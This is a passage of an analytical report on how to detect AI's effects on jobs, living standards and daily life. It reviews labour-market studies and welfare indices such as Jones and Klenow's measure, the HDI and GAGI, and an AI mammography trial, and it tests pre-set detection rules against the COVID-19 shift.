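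These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in employment, but weaker evidence against the start of a historic change. The internet spread during the calmest period that Deming and colleagues measured, so the comparison sets a low standard. More importantly, the study covers only 33 months. Farming's share of American employment fell by about 4 percentage points per decade, or 1.1 points in 33 months. If AI had been pushing people out of office work at the same rate, the Yale index would have risen by about 0.011, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary change. The article says its method could miss a small fire on the stove but would detect a burning house. However, the method could also have missed the mechanisation of American farming for years.

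A more recent report does find a large shortfall in white-collar jobs. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US projected white-collar employment forward from its growth between 2005 and 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States had about 31.9 million such jobs, 1.5 million fewer than projected. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

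The fall of 700,000 is firmer evidence than the shortfall of 1.5 million, which is calculated by assuming that office jobs would otherwise have kept growing at their old pace. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. They also think employers are hiring less rather than laying people off, which would affect young people first.

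### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, divided them into five groups, and compared employment in November 2022 with employment in June 2026.

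Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Since 0.89/1.10 = 0.81, their employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The same calculation gave 15% for July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Employers seem to have opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and this decline has been at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used the AI model Claude to carry out tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly used it to assist with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily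 than knowledge from experience, which would put new graduates at a disadvantage.

The Yale and ADP findings are compatible. The two most exposed occupation groups employed about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. If employment fell 11% in those groups and rose 10% elsewhere, their share would fall by 5 points, to about 52%. But this age group makes up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. If nothing changed for older workers, the overall mix would shift by about half a point, too little to stand out in an index for the whole workforce.

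The share of the gap that comes from AI is much less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. They tested other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for differences between them. The table gives the gap in employment growth, in percentage points, for workers aged 22 to 25.

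| Adjustment | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap. Education explains half or more of it, and the gap that remains after adjusting for all three could be due to chance. The table is consistent with either of two explanations. The job market may have worsened for graduates in general, for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may affect graduates' work most, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

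Timing is another reason for doubt, because exposed and unexposed occupations were already following different paths before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Brookings describes a study of job advertisements by Iscenko and Millet, who found a larger decline in exposed occupations but also found that it began in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

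The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the same team traces the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than average, and few have under ten employees.

Other studies of graduates have reached different conclusions. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares people by college major. For new graduates in the majors most exposed to AI, it finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly employment survey to study June to August 2026. They found no jump in recent graduates'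 unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added nearly 2 percentage points to the unemployment rate but did not change the conclusion.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café is employed, so she does not raise the unemployment rate that Fairlie and Wu examined. But the ADP records would not count her as a programmer, and the Census Bureau's earnings figures would include her low pay. Unemployment could stay level while young people's occupations changed a great deal. This would not explain the whole 5-point fall in employment unless many of the graduates without jobs had stopped looking for work or returned to study.

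Job postings show a small change in the same direction as the ADP data. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the share of postings aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. On balance, young people have probably found it harder to enter exposed occupations since 2022. The case that AI is a major cause has strengthened as the gap has widened, but the education adjustment leaves it unproven.

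### When turnover is too low or too high

Turnover can miss even a very large effect of AI, because it measures how jobs are divided among occupations, not how many jobs there are. Suppose 60 of every 100 adults work, and AI eliminates half the jobs in every occupation. Each occupation's share of jobs stays the same, so D = 0. Adding "not working" as a category solves this problem, because its share would rise from 40% to 70% and D would be 0.30.

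Job counts also miss cuts in hours. If every accountant went from five days a week to three, the number of accountants would not change. Employers might also cut pay instead of jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 for Apollo, an investment firm. They estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations that used AI most, with the largest effect on the lowest-paid workers and no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with young people losing jobs while base pay held steady. The two studies cover different workers and define exposure differently, so they could both be right, but seeing either pattern requires data on both pay and jobs.

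Turnover can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Imports from China eliminated many American factory jobs after 2000. Atkinson and Wu assumed that trade caused half of the losses in manufacturing occupations in the 2000s and a quarter in the 1980s, but these were rough judgements. An ageing population needs more nurses and carers. The number of American childcare workers nearly doubled between 1990 and 2010, partly because more families wanted both parents to work.

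Recessions cause temporary turnover. Builders lose their jobs when construction slows and return when it recovers, so an index that measures turnover from a boom to a slump will be too high. Atkinson and Wu reduced this problem by comparing dates ten years apart. Ten years have not yet passed since 2022, so anyone looking for AI's effects since then has to separate them from the business cycle in other ways.

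Company announcements are unreliable for this purpose. Martha Gimbel, one of the Yale researchers, told Fortune (2026) that AI gives chief executives a convenient excuse for layoffs. An executive who misjudged the economy would rather tell shareholders that the company is preparing for the future.

### A changing job mix and changing jobs

Turnover in the mix of occupations differs from the rate at which individual workers change jobs. If a nurse becomes a teacher and a teacher becomes a nurse, two people have new careers but the mix is the same. American employers shed jobs equal to 5.7% of total employment in a single quarter of 2015, according to Atkinson and Wu, even though occupational turnover was at its lowest level on record. Similar jobs elsewhere offset most of those losses.

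The mix of occupations can also change a great deal without anyone losing a job. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, a quarter of the people in an occupation retire every ten years, so the occupation would shrink by 25% in a decade if employers hired no replacements. Farming's share of American employment fell by 20% to 25% per decade for a century, so retirement and young people choosing other work could in principle have accounted for most of the decline. In practice, many families had to leave for the cities, and Deming and colleagues point out that their index does not capture this disruption.

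Lift operators show how slowly an occupation can disappear. Otis developed the self-service lift in the 1920s, but the United States still had 114,473 lift operators in 1950. By 1990 it had almost none. An operator hired in 1925 could have stayed in the job until retirement.

A forecaster should therefore measure the two kinds of turnover separately. Layoffs and job changes show how much disruption existing workers face, while people's first jobs show where the mix of occupations is heading. In the ADP records, both hiring and departures have slowed since 2022. Most programmers in their forties have kept their jobs, and layoff counts don't include a 23-year-old who never gets a first programming job.

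## Measuring living standards

Changing occupations can leave someone better or worse off, and job statistics do not show which. Measures of living standards record how much people can afford, how long and how healthily they live, and how they feel about their lives. AI's effects on these would matter most to people, but they can take decades to appear.

### Separate outcomes or one number

Analysts can follow several outcomes separately or combine them into one index. Each outcome has its own blind spot.

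| Outcome | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Median real income | What the household in the middle can afford | Gains and losses among the rich and the poor |
| Life expectancy at birth | How long a newborn would live at this year's death rates | Illness that does not kill |
| Health | Rates of disease, or how people rate their own health | Better diagnosis, which can look like more disease |
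| Housing | Space, crowding, and rent as a share of income | Whether people can live near work and family |
| Leisure | Hours free of paid and unpaid work | Whether people wanted the free time or lost their jobs |
| Life satisfaction | How people rate their lives, usually from 0 to 10 | Improvements that people have got used to |

A single number is easier to use as a target than several separate ones. Zakaria Zoundi of the UN Development Programme notes that Brunei aims to rank among the world's top ten countries for quality of life by 2035, as measured by the Human Development Index. A single number also makes it harder to pick whichever result suits an argument. If six unrelated outcomes each have a 10% chance of looking unusual in a given year, there is a 47% chance that at least one will.

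The main objection to combining outcomes is that a gain in one can hide a disaster in another. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that advanced AI could raise output while weakening health, social trust or people's control over their own lives. She therefore wants a critical threshold for each outcome, below which no gain elsewhere can compensate. Any single index has to allow some trade-offs, so its formula matters a great deal.

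### Jones and Klenow's measure

*Beyond GDP?*, by the economists Jones and Klenow (2010), presents the most carefully justified index. They imagine someone who will live a whole life as a random resident of a country, without knowing how rich they will be, how much they will work, or when they will die. Jones and Klenow then ask what fraction of American consumption would make life in the United States exactly as attractive to this person as life in, say, France. That fraction, λ, is France's consumption-equivalent welfare.

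In the simplest version of the formula, the symbols with a zero refer to the United States and those without refer to the other country:

log λ = u(e − e₀)/e₀ + (log c − log c₀) + (v(ℓ) − v(ℓ₀)) − ½(σ² − σ₀²)

- *Life expectancy* is e. The formula multiplies the percentage difference in life expectancy by u, the value of a year of life in the other country. That value depends on the country's consumption, leisure and inequality, plus a constant. Jones and Klenow chose the constant so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million.
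- *Consumption* per person is c, and includes government services. Income that a country invests does not count until it leads to more consumption.
- *Leisure* is ℓ, the share of waking time not spent at work, and v(ℓ) is its value. The burden of work rises with the square of the hours, so a long working day is more than twice as bad as one half its length.
- *Inequality* is σ², the variance of the logarithm of consumption. It lowers welfare because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

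In 2007, French income per person was 70.3% of the American level. The table shows how each term changes the comparison.

| | France | United States | Effect on France's relative welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 80.8 years | 77.8 years | +19% |
| Consumption as a share of income | 77.6% | 84.5% | −8% |
| Hours of work per person per year | 613 | 836 | +7% |
| Spread of consumption (σ) | 0.471 | 0.658 | +11% |

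The inequality term, for example, is ½(0.658² − 0.471²), or 0.106, which raises welfare by 11%. Multiplying the income figure by all four effects gives 70.3 × 1.19 × 0.92 × 1.07 × 1.11, so French welfare was about 91.5% of the American level. A more detailed calculation from household surveys gives 92% for 2005, when French income was 67% of American income.

Life expectancy has the largest effect because the formula assigns a high value to life. At American levels of consumption, leisure and inequality, losing ten years of life expectancy would cancel out a doubling of consumption. Ruan's objection applies here, since an AI boom that doubled consumption and shortened lives by ten years would leave the measure unchanged.

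The leisure term creates a different problem for studying AI because it doesn't separate chosen leisure from unemployment. If AI halved Americans' working hours and consumption stayed the same, the formula would show welfare rising by about 12% in either case.

### How closely it follows GDP

Jones and Klenow's results are good evidence for using GDP to measure living standards. They found a correlation of 0.98 between welfare and GDP per person across the 13 countries with detailed surveys, and 0.96 across 152 countries using cruder data. Growth rates matter more for detecting a transformation, and the correlation between growth in welfare and growth in GDP per person was 0.97 across nine countries. Adding lifespan, leisure and inequality changed the typical country's growth rate by only about one percentage point a year. If GDP per person grew by 20% a year, a correction of that size would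 hardly matter.

Welfare and income are so highly correlated partly because incomes vary so much between countries. The richest country in the detailed sample had more than 64 times the income of the poorest, while a country's welfare typically differed from its income by about 35%. Consumption is also part of both measures, so they would move together to some extent anyway. For individual countries, the gap between welfare and income can be very large.

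| Country, 2007 | GDP per person (US = 100) | Welfare (US = 100) | Main reasons for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 70 | 92 | Longer lives, shorter hours, less inequality |
| Norway | 113 | 81 | Saved much of its oil income |
| Singapore | 117 | 57 | Consumed only 43% of its income and worked long hours |
| Botswana | 25 | 4 | AIDS, inequality and low consumption |

Botswana had one of the world's fastest-growing economies between 1980 and 2007, with GDP per person rising by 6.3% a year. Over the same period, AIDS cut life expectancy from 60.5 to 52.1 years, and welfare grew by only 2.9% a year. Japan and the United States had almost the same income growth, but Japanese welfare grew by 4.0% a year and American welfare by 3.1%, because the Japanese gained more years of life and worked less.

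Singapore is the most relevant case for AI, because a boom in data centres could also raise GDP without giving households much more to consume. A strong past correlation is weaker evidence about an economy that invests most of its new output, because it comes from a time when countries invested a moderate share of their income.

The measure assumes that everyone has the same preferences and leaves out illness, crime, the environment and political freedom. For very poor countries, the result depends heavily on whose standards set the value of a year of life. American welfare was 106 times Malawi's by Malawian standards and 796 times by American ones. The index also describes a single year and assumes that leisure and death rates at each age will stay constant (Jones and Klenow 2016, *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”*). It therefore handles periods of transition badly, which would include a transformation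 by AI.

### The Human Development Index and GAGI

The best-known combined index is the Human Development Index (HDI), which UNDP publishes for nearly every country. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) describe the calculation. Each of three components gets a score between 0 and 1:

- Health is life expectancy, on a scale from 20 to 85 years.
- Education averages the schooling that adults have had and the schooling that children can expect.
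- Income is the logarithm of national income per person, on a scale from $100 to $75,000.

The HDI is the cube root of its three scores multiplied together. It is simple to check, but economic theory gives no reason to weight the three equally. Jones and Klenow cite the economist Martin Ravallion, who calls such measures "mashup indices".

The HDI is almost useless for detecting an AI boom in a rich country because it doesn't count income above $75,000 per person. According to UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025), the United States had an income of $73,650 per person in 2023 and an HDI of 0.938. Even a tenfold rise in American output would therefore lift its HDI by less than 0.001. For the world, with an average income of $20,327, doubling income would raise the HDI from 0.756 to about 0.79.

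UNDP also publishes an inequality-adjusted HDI, which reduces each component's score according to how unequally that component is distributed. For income, the reduction is 1 − g/μ, where μ is the ordinary average and g is the geometric mean, which gives more weight to low incomes.

*GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026) proposes a Gini-Adjusted GDP-per-Capita Index, intended partly for monitoring AI. The index is GDP per person multiplied by 1 − G and divided by the consumer price index, expressed relative to its 2010 value. G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has it all. All three inputs are public, so anyone can compute GAGI every year. In each G7 economy, GAGI has grown more slowly than GDP per person since 2010, and the gap widened after 2022.

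That gap is weak evidence that inequality or AI has been holding back living standards, because the GDP figures are already in constant prices and the formula appears to adjust for inflation twice. Kandasamy replies that GDP's price index covers what a country produces, while consumer prices cover what households buy. But this would justify correcting only for the difference between the two indices, not dividing by the whole rise in consumer prices.

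Suppose real GDP per person grows by 20%, both price indices rise by 40% and inequality stays the same. GAGI would be 1.20/1.40 = 0.86, a fall of 14%, even though the average person could afford a fifth more. In the United States, the rise in the Gini coefficient from 0.400 to 0.418 lowers GAGI by only 3%, while the 24.6% rise in consumer prices between January 2019 and March 2026 lowers it by 20%. The gap probably widened after 2022 mainly because of inflation. Kandasamy suggests recomputing the index with inflation removed only once, but has not yet done so.

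### If output doubled and median income stood still

An example shows how differently these measures treat the same event. In an imaginary country of 100 people, 80 earn $25,000 each and 20 earn $100,000 each. AI then doubles total output, and all the gains go to the richer group, who now earn $300,000 each. Prices, working hours, schooling and life expectancy do not change, and everyone spends what they earn.

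| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| GDP per person | +100% |
| GAGI | +29% |
| Consumption-equivalent welfare | +25% |
| HDI | +3% |
| Median income | 0% |
| Inequality-adjusted HDI | −12% |

Consumption-equivalent welfare rises because a fifth of the population can now consume three times as much, and nobody consumes less. GAGI shows a similar improvement only because prices are stable. If consumer prices had risen by 29%, GAGI would have shown no improvement.

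The inequality-adjusted HDI falls even though nobody has become poorer. It measures income on a logarithmic scale with a ceiling, so the extra income raises the index only slightly, while the full increase in inequality lowers it. Someone who considers inequality harmful in itself might accept that result, but someone who wants to know whether people can afford more would find it misleading.

Only median income shows directly when the typical person has gained nothing. But it would not change if the poorest third lost half their income, so analysts should publish it with figures for the poorest and richest groups. In the United States, real median household income grew by 1.7% a year from 2010 to 2024, compared with 2.4% for the top 5%, according to figures collected by Kandasamy. Over the whole period, the typical household's income rose by 27% and that of the top 5% by 39%.

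### Why living standards can lag or fall

New technology can raise output for decades before most people benefit, as during Engels' pause in Britain. In high-income countries, output per worker rose by 29% between 1999 and 2024 while real wages rose by 15%, according to International Labour Organization figures that Kandasamy cites. If AI shifts more income to the owners of machines, typical incomes will depend more on taxes, benefits and who owns shares.

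Higher housing costs can cancel out a pay rise. Shelter makes up about 35% of the American consumption basket. If AI raised everyone's pay by 10% but people then bid up rents by 30% in cities that built no new homes, the cost of living there would rise by about 10.6%, and tenants would be no better off. Landlords would gain, as would homeowners who sold and moved somewhere cheaper.

Public services determine who gets many of AI's benefits in health and education. An AI system that detects disease early helps patients only if a clinic has staff to treat them. Like GDP, Jones and Klenow's measure values government services at what they cost to provide, so better hospital treatment on the same budget would raise measured welfare only if patients lived longer.

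People also get used to improvements. A common survey question asks them to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best life they can imagine for themselves. If AI makes a better life imaginable, someone might answer 7 both before and after a large improvement. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that Americans' average happiness had not clearly risen since the 1940s, despite rapid income growth. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers later challenged his conclusion, using data from many more countries to show that people in richer ones were consistently more satisfied.

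Adaptation is probably only partial. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found that Swedish lottery players who won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. Life satisfaction is therefore worth tracking, especially for signs of harm, such as a loss of purpose among people who no longer have jobs. But it is a poor measure of the size of an improvement, because a country that averages 7 out of 10 can rise by at most three points, however much its people's lives improve.

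Publication adds a further delay, since UNDP's 2025 tables give figures for 2023. The rise in global human development projected in the 2025 report was the smallest since 1990, apart from the crisis years of 2020 and 2021, according to IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development* (2025). Anyone using the HDI to detect AI's benefits would have seen progress slow while chatbots were spreading.

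### From a better scan to a longer life

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how long a better procedure can take to improve a population's health. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two screening methods between April 2021 and December 2022, and reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026). Under the standard method, two radiologists read every scan. Under the other, AI software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

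The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. These cancers are often more aggressive than those found at screening. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
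| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI-supported screening found a larger share of cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. An interim analysis also found that it reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. The random assignment makes it convincing that AI caused these improvements in the procedure.

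The evidence on interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it did. They acknowledge, in a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), that the trial was not large enough to establish that AI was better.

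Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. The other 65 may be tumours that standard screening would have caught in a later round, or tumours that would never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish the two. Until then, health statistics could seem to worsen, since the AI group had 18% more recorded breast cancers than the standard group.

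Two years was too short for the trial to show whether AI saved lives, and a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes lower mortality only as a potential benefit. *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials* (Heijnsdijk, Csanádi and colleagues, 2019) used a computer model to estimate how long such evidence would take, comparing regular breast screening with no screening. In the model, screening had prevented about one breast cancer death per 1,000 women after ten years. To detect a fall in deaths from all causes, a trial would need more than 300,000 women in each group and at least 16 years of follow-up.

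A trial comparing two ways of screening would have to be larger still, because the difference between them is smaller. Even if the Swedish trial had been big enough, its first participants would not reach their sixteenth year until 2037.

National life expectancy would be even less informative. In the model, screening added 88 years of life per 1,000 women, or about 32 days each. The average over men and women is roughly 16 days, too little to change a life expectancy of 79.3 years by a tenth of a year. AI could improve dozens of procedures by this much before the national figure clearly changed. Counts of advanced disease should change sooner. In the Swedish trial, doctors found 38 large interval cancers in the AI group and 48 in the standard group, and a health service could count such cancers every year.

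## Deciding whether a change is large enough and due to AI

To judge whether a measured change in daily life shows that AI is transforming society, people have to decide how large the change must be, how long it must last and what else could have caused it. They should write down their rules before seeing the data, because people who decide afterwards can nearly always find a comparison that supports what they already believed.

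### Setting the rules in advance

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) committee that dates American recessions has a similar problem. It considers how deep a downturn is, how long it lasts and how widely it spreads through the economy. Under NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, a downturn must meet each criterion to some degree, but an extreme result on one can partly make up for a weak result on another.

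A test for transformative AI could use the same criteria, plus a fixed population and a baseline period that ends before the change begins. The rules below are hypothetical.

| Decision | Hypothetical rule |
|---|---|
| Population | US adults aged 25 to 64, with a constant age mix |
| Indicator | Minutes of unpaid household work per day |
| Baseline period | 2003–2019 |
| Size | At least 5 years of ordinary change per calendar year, and at least 15 minutes in total |
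| Breadth | Large changes in at least three of four areas: time use, consumption, occupations and living standards |
| Duration | The change still meets the size rule three years later |

The number of "years of ordinary change" is the size of a change divided by the baseline pace, the amount the indicator normally changed in a year. Suppose household work fell by 1 minute a year during the baseline period, then by a total of 24 minutes between 2027 and 2030. That is 24 years of ordinary change in 3 calendar years, or 8 per calendar year. If the survey's margin of error were 6 minutes either way, the rate would be between 6 and 10 per calendar year, so the change would pass the size rule. If the fall had shrunk to 10 minutes by 2033, the change would fail the duration rule.

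This unit puts minutes, spending shares and job shares on a common scale. It also works for GDP, where Davidson's threshold of 30% growth means about ten years of ordinary growth in each calendar year.

The 15-minute minimum keeps trivial changes from looking enormous when the baseline changes very slowly. If time spent on pet care normally rose by 0.1 minutes a year, a 3-minute increase would count as 30 years of ordinary change. Indicators that rise and fall without a trend cause the same problem, because their average yearly change is close to zero. For those indicators, analysts can compare the new change with every earlier change over a period of the same length.

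### Testing the rules on 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic is a good test of any procedure for attributing change to AI, because it changed daily life suddenly and AI did not cause it. The procedure should detect the change without attributing it to AI.

Most of the figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose time diaries for 2019 and 2020 cover May to December. There were no interviews from mid-March to early May 2020, so the diaries don't cover the first weeks of lockdown. *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) gives the figures for full workdays at home, except those for 2025, which come from *The Great Shift to Remote Work Has Hit a New Normal* (Fox, 2025). The figures for time away from home come from *Not Going Out is the "New Normal" Post-Covid, Say Experts*, which summarises a study by Eric Morris, Samuel Speroni and Brian Taylor.

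| Measure | 2019 | During the pandemic | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers doing some work at home on days they worked | 22% | 42% (2020) | 35% (2025) |
| Full paid workdays at home | 7.2% | 61.5% (May 2020) | 27.7% (2025) |
| Activities away from home, per day | 334 minutes | 271 minutes (2021) | 281 minutes (2023) |
| Travel, per day | 73 minutes | 47 minutes (2020) | About 12 minutes below 2019 (2023) |
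| Television, per day | 2.7 hours | 3.1 hours (2020) | 2.6 hours (2025) |
| Socialising, per day | 40 minutes | 32 minutes (2020) | 35 minutes (2025) |
| Sleep, per day | 8.8 hours | 9.0 hours (2020) | 9.0 hours (2025) |

Across all the main activities in the diaries, the dissimilarity index between 2019 and 2020 is about 56 minutes a day, compared with 45 minutes between 2003 and 2025. The comparison is not exact, because the 2020 tables list travel separately while the others include it in each activity. But even if all the lost travel time belonged to activities that otherwise grew, the change would still be about 30 minutes. Americans' use of time ordinarily changes by about 2 minutes a year, so the change from 2019 to 2020 was equivalent to between 15 and 28 years of ordinary change.

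Occupational turnover from 2010 to 2022 was also the highest since the 1970s. By 2023 the country had nearly half a million fewer secretaries and administrative assistants than a decade earlier, and four million more managers. Deming and colleagues could not yet separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic.

US GDP fell 9.0% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose 7.5% in the third, which left it about 2% lower than in the first quarter. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2020) reported these changes as annual rates, a fall of 31.4% and a rise of 33.4%. An annual rate is the change that would result if one quarter's pace continued for a year.

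| Rule | Result for the pandemic |
|---|---|
| GDP grows at an annual rate of at least 30% in one quarter | False alarm |
| GDP grows by at least 30% over a full year | No alarm |
| Time use changes by at least 10 ordinary years in one year | False alarm |
| Occupational turnover is the highest since the 1970s | False alarm |
| A change passes the size rule and lasts three years | Alarm for working from home and time away from home, but not for television |

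The duration rule removes many of the false alarms. Television viewing returned to about its earlier level, and so did studying at home. *Homebound* (Sharkey, 2024), which uses the same time diaries, found that the share of education time spent at home was 12 percentage points above its 2003 level in both 2019 and 2022. The share of work time spent at home was 2 points above its 2003 level in 2019 and 14 points above it in 2022.

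Shopify, which makes software for online shops, lost money by assuming too early that a change would last. It bet that the online share of retail spending would permanently jump ahead by five or even ten years, and hired accordingly. In July 2022 it cut about 10% of its staff (Fortune, 2022). Its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, wrote that the share was returning to roughly where pre-pandemic data would have put it, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Cuts Workforce 10% as Ecommerce Demand Cools*.

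NBER's committee also decided early, and it was right to. It declared a recession on 8 June 2020, before it knew how long the downturn would last, because the fall was so deep and widespread. The recession turned out to have lasted two months. Unlike a recession, a transformation cannot be brief, so a test for transformative AI should never accept a short-lived change because it is extreme.

Working from home lasted partly because people learned from it. Barrero, Bloom and Davis found that most American workers were pleasantly surprised by how productive they were at home, and that employers planned more remote work where the surprise was larger. Firms and households had also bought equipment, and remote work had lost much of its stigma. Watching extra television, by contrast, mostly filled time while other activities were unavailable. New skills and equipment are therefore early signs that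 a change will last, but we still have to wait to see whether it does.

### How many years of change?

The same jump can equal very different numbers of years of ordinary change. Barrero, Bloom and Davis calculated in *The Evolution of Working from Home* (2023) that the share of workdays at home rose from about 5% in 2019 to 25% in 2023, "equivalent to about 35 years of pre-pandemic growth". The share had doubled roughly every 15 years before the pandemic, so a fivefold increase, or 2.3 doublings, would have taken about 35 years.

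That calculation measures ordinary change as a percentage, but measuring it in percentage points would be just as reasonable. The share rose from 0.4% in 1965 to about 5% in 2019, or 0.085 points a year. At that pace, a rise of 20 points would take about 235 years. Proportional growth fits a technology that is still spreading, but it can't continue indefinitely, because no share can exceed 100%.

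The result also depends on the data used. In their other paper, the same three economists used time diaries for 2019 and a newer survey for 2023, and the share rose from 7.2% to 28%. By the doubling method, that is 29 years rather than 35. AEI, a Washington think tank, criticised joining the newer survey to older ones, because a different survey may produce a different figure even if behaviour hasn't changed.

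Time away from home has a similar range. It fell by about 1.8 minutes a year from 2003 to 2019, so the further fall of 53 minutes by 2023 equals 29 years of change at that rate. *Going Nowhere Fast* (Taylor, Chiu and colleagues) gives a total fall of 38 minutes before the pandemic, or 2.4 a year, which reduces the result to 22 years. Spread over four calendar years, the change is 7.4 or 5.6 ordinary years per calendar year. It passes the hypothetical size rule on both baselines, but with a threshold of 7 it would pass only on the first.

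### Separating AI from other causes

The shift to working from home was fast and lasting, so an observer would have needed a test of causes to avoid crediting it to AI. The usual method, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group that the suspected cause affects strongly with the change in a group that it affects weakly. If E and U are the averages for the more and less exposed groups, and 0 and 1 mean before and after, the estimated effect is (E₁ − E₀) − (U₁ − U₀).

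In the pandemic, workers with degrees were the exposed group, since many of their jobs could move online. The share who worked at home on days they worked rose from 37% to 65%, while among workers with only a high school diploma it rose from 13% to 19%. The estimated additional effect on graduates is 28 − 6, or 22 percentage points. The pandemic probably caused much of the 6-point rise as well, so this estimate leaves out part of its total effect on graduates.

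Researchers can make the same kind of comparison for AI in several ways.

| Exposed to AI | Less exposed | What else could cause a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on household paperwork | Time spent washing dishes | Simpler tax rules |
| Programmers | Electricians | Interest rates or a building boom |
| Households that adopted AI early | Similar households that did not | Adopters' habits may already have been changing |
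| Countries where an AI service launched early | Countries where it launched later | Different laws, incomes and industries |

Researchers should rank exposure using data collected before the change. In 2020, Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used descriptions of occupations to estimate that, before the pandemic, 37% of American workers held jobs that could be done entirely from home. If researchers had instead waited to see which jobs moved home and called those exposed, they would certainly have found an effect.

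Researchers then need to check that the two groups were changing at the same pace beforehand. They can also repeat the calculation for a false date, such as five years before the technology arrived. If a gap appears then too, something other than the technology is producing it. Finally, groups with more exposure should change more. For example, countries with longer and stricter lockdowns still had more home working in 2022, though differences in home size and industry mix may explain part of that.

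Workers whose jobs are equally exposed to a technology can differ in how much they use it. In 2022, 45% of Honda's American job advertisements for engineers allowed some remote work, compared with 23% at General Motors, 8% at Ford and none at Tesla. All four had been near zero in 2019. The jobs were similar, so the companies' choices probably account for most of the difference. A study of AI that has data only on people's occupations will miss such differences between employers.

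Asking people what caused a change is a poor substitute for a comparison. When Barrero and colleagues asked in 2022 how working from home affected productivity, workers reported an average gain of 7.4% and managers reported an average loss of 3.5%.

*Common shocks* are events that affect both groups but not equally. Many office jobs are both highly exposed to AI and easy to do from home, so the pandemic and AI could produce the same pattern across occupations. A well-chosen comparison group can help. Natalia Emanuel and Emma Harrington studied a large American company that had both office-based and remote call-centre workers before the pandemic, then sent everyone home in April 2020. Both groups experienced the pandemic, but only the office-based workers changed their place of work. Their call volumes fell by 8% relative to those of workers who had always been remote.

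Self-selection occurs when people choose whether to adopt a technology. Employees who split the week between home and office are the highest-paid group on average, but they are mostly graduates and managers, so this doesn't show that working from home raised their pay. Some people have probably also become self-employed in order to work at home. In 2023, 48% of self-employed Americans outside contract and gig work were fully remote, compared with 12% of employees. Likewise, a family that adopts an AI agent may have more free time afterwards because it was already trying to simplify its life.

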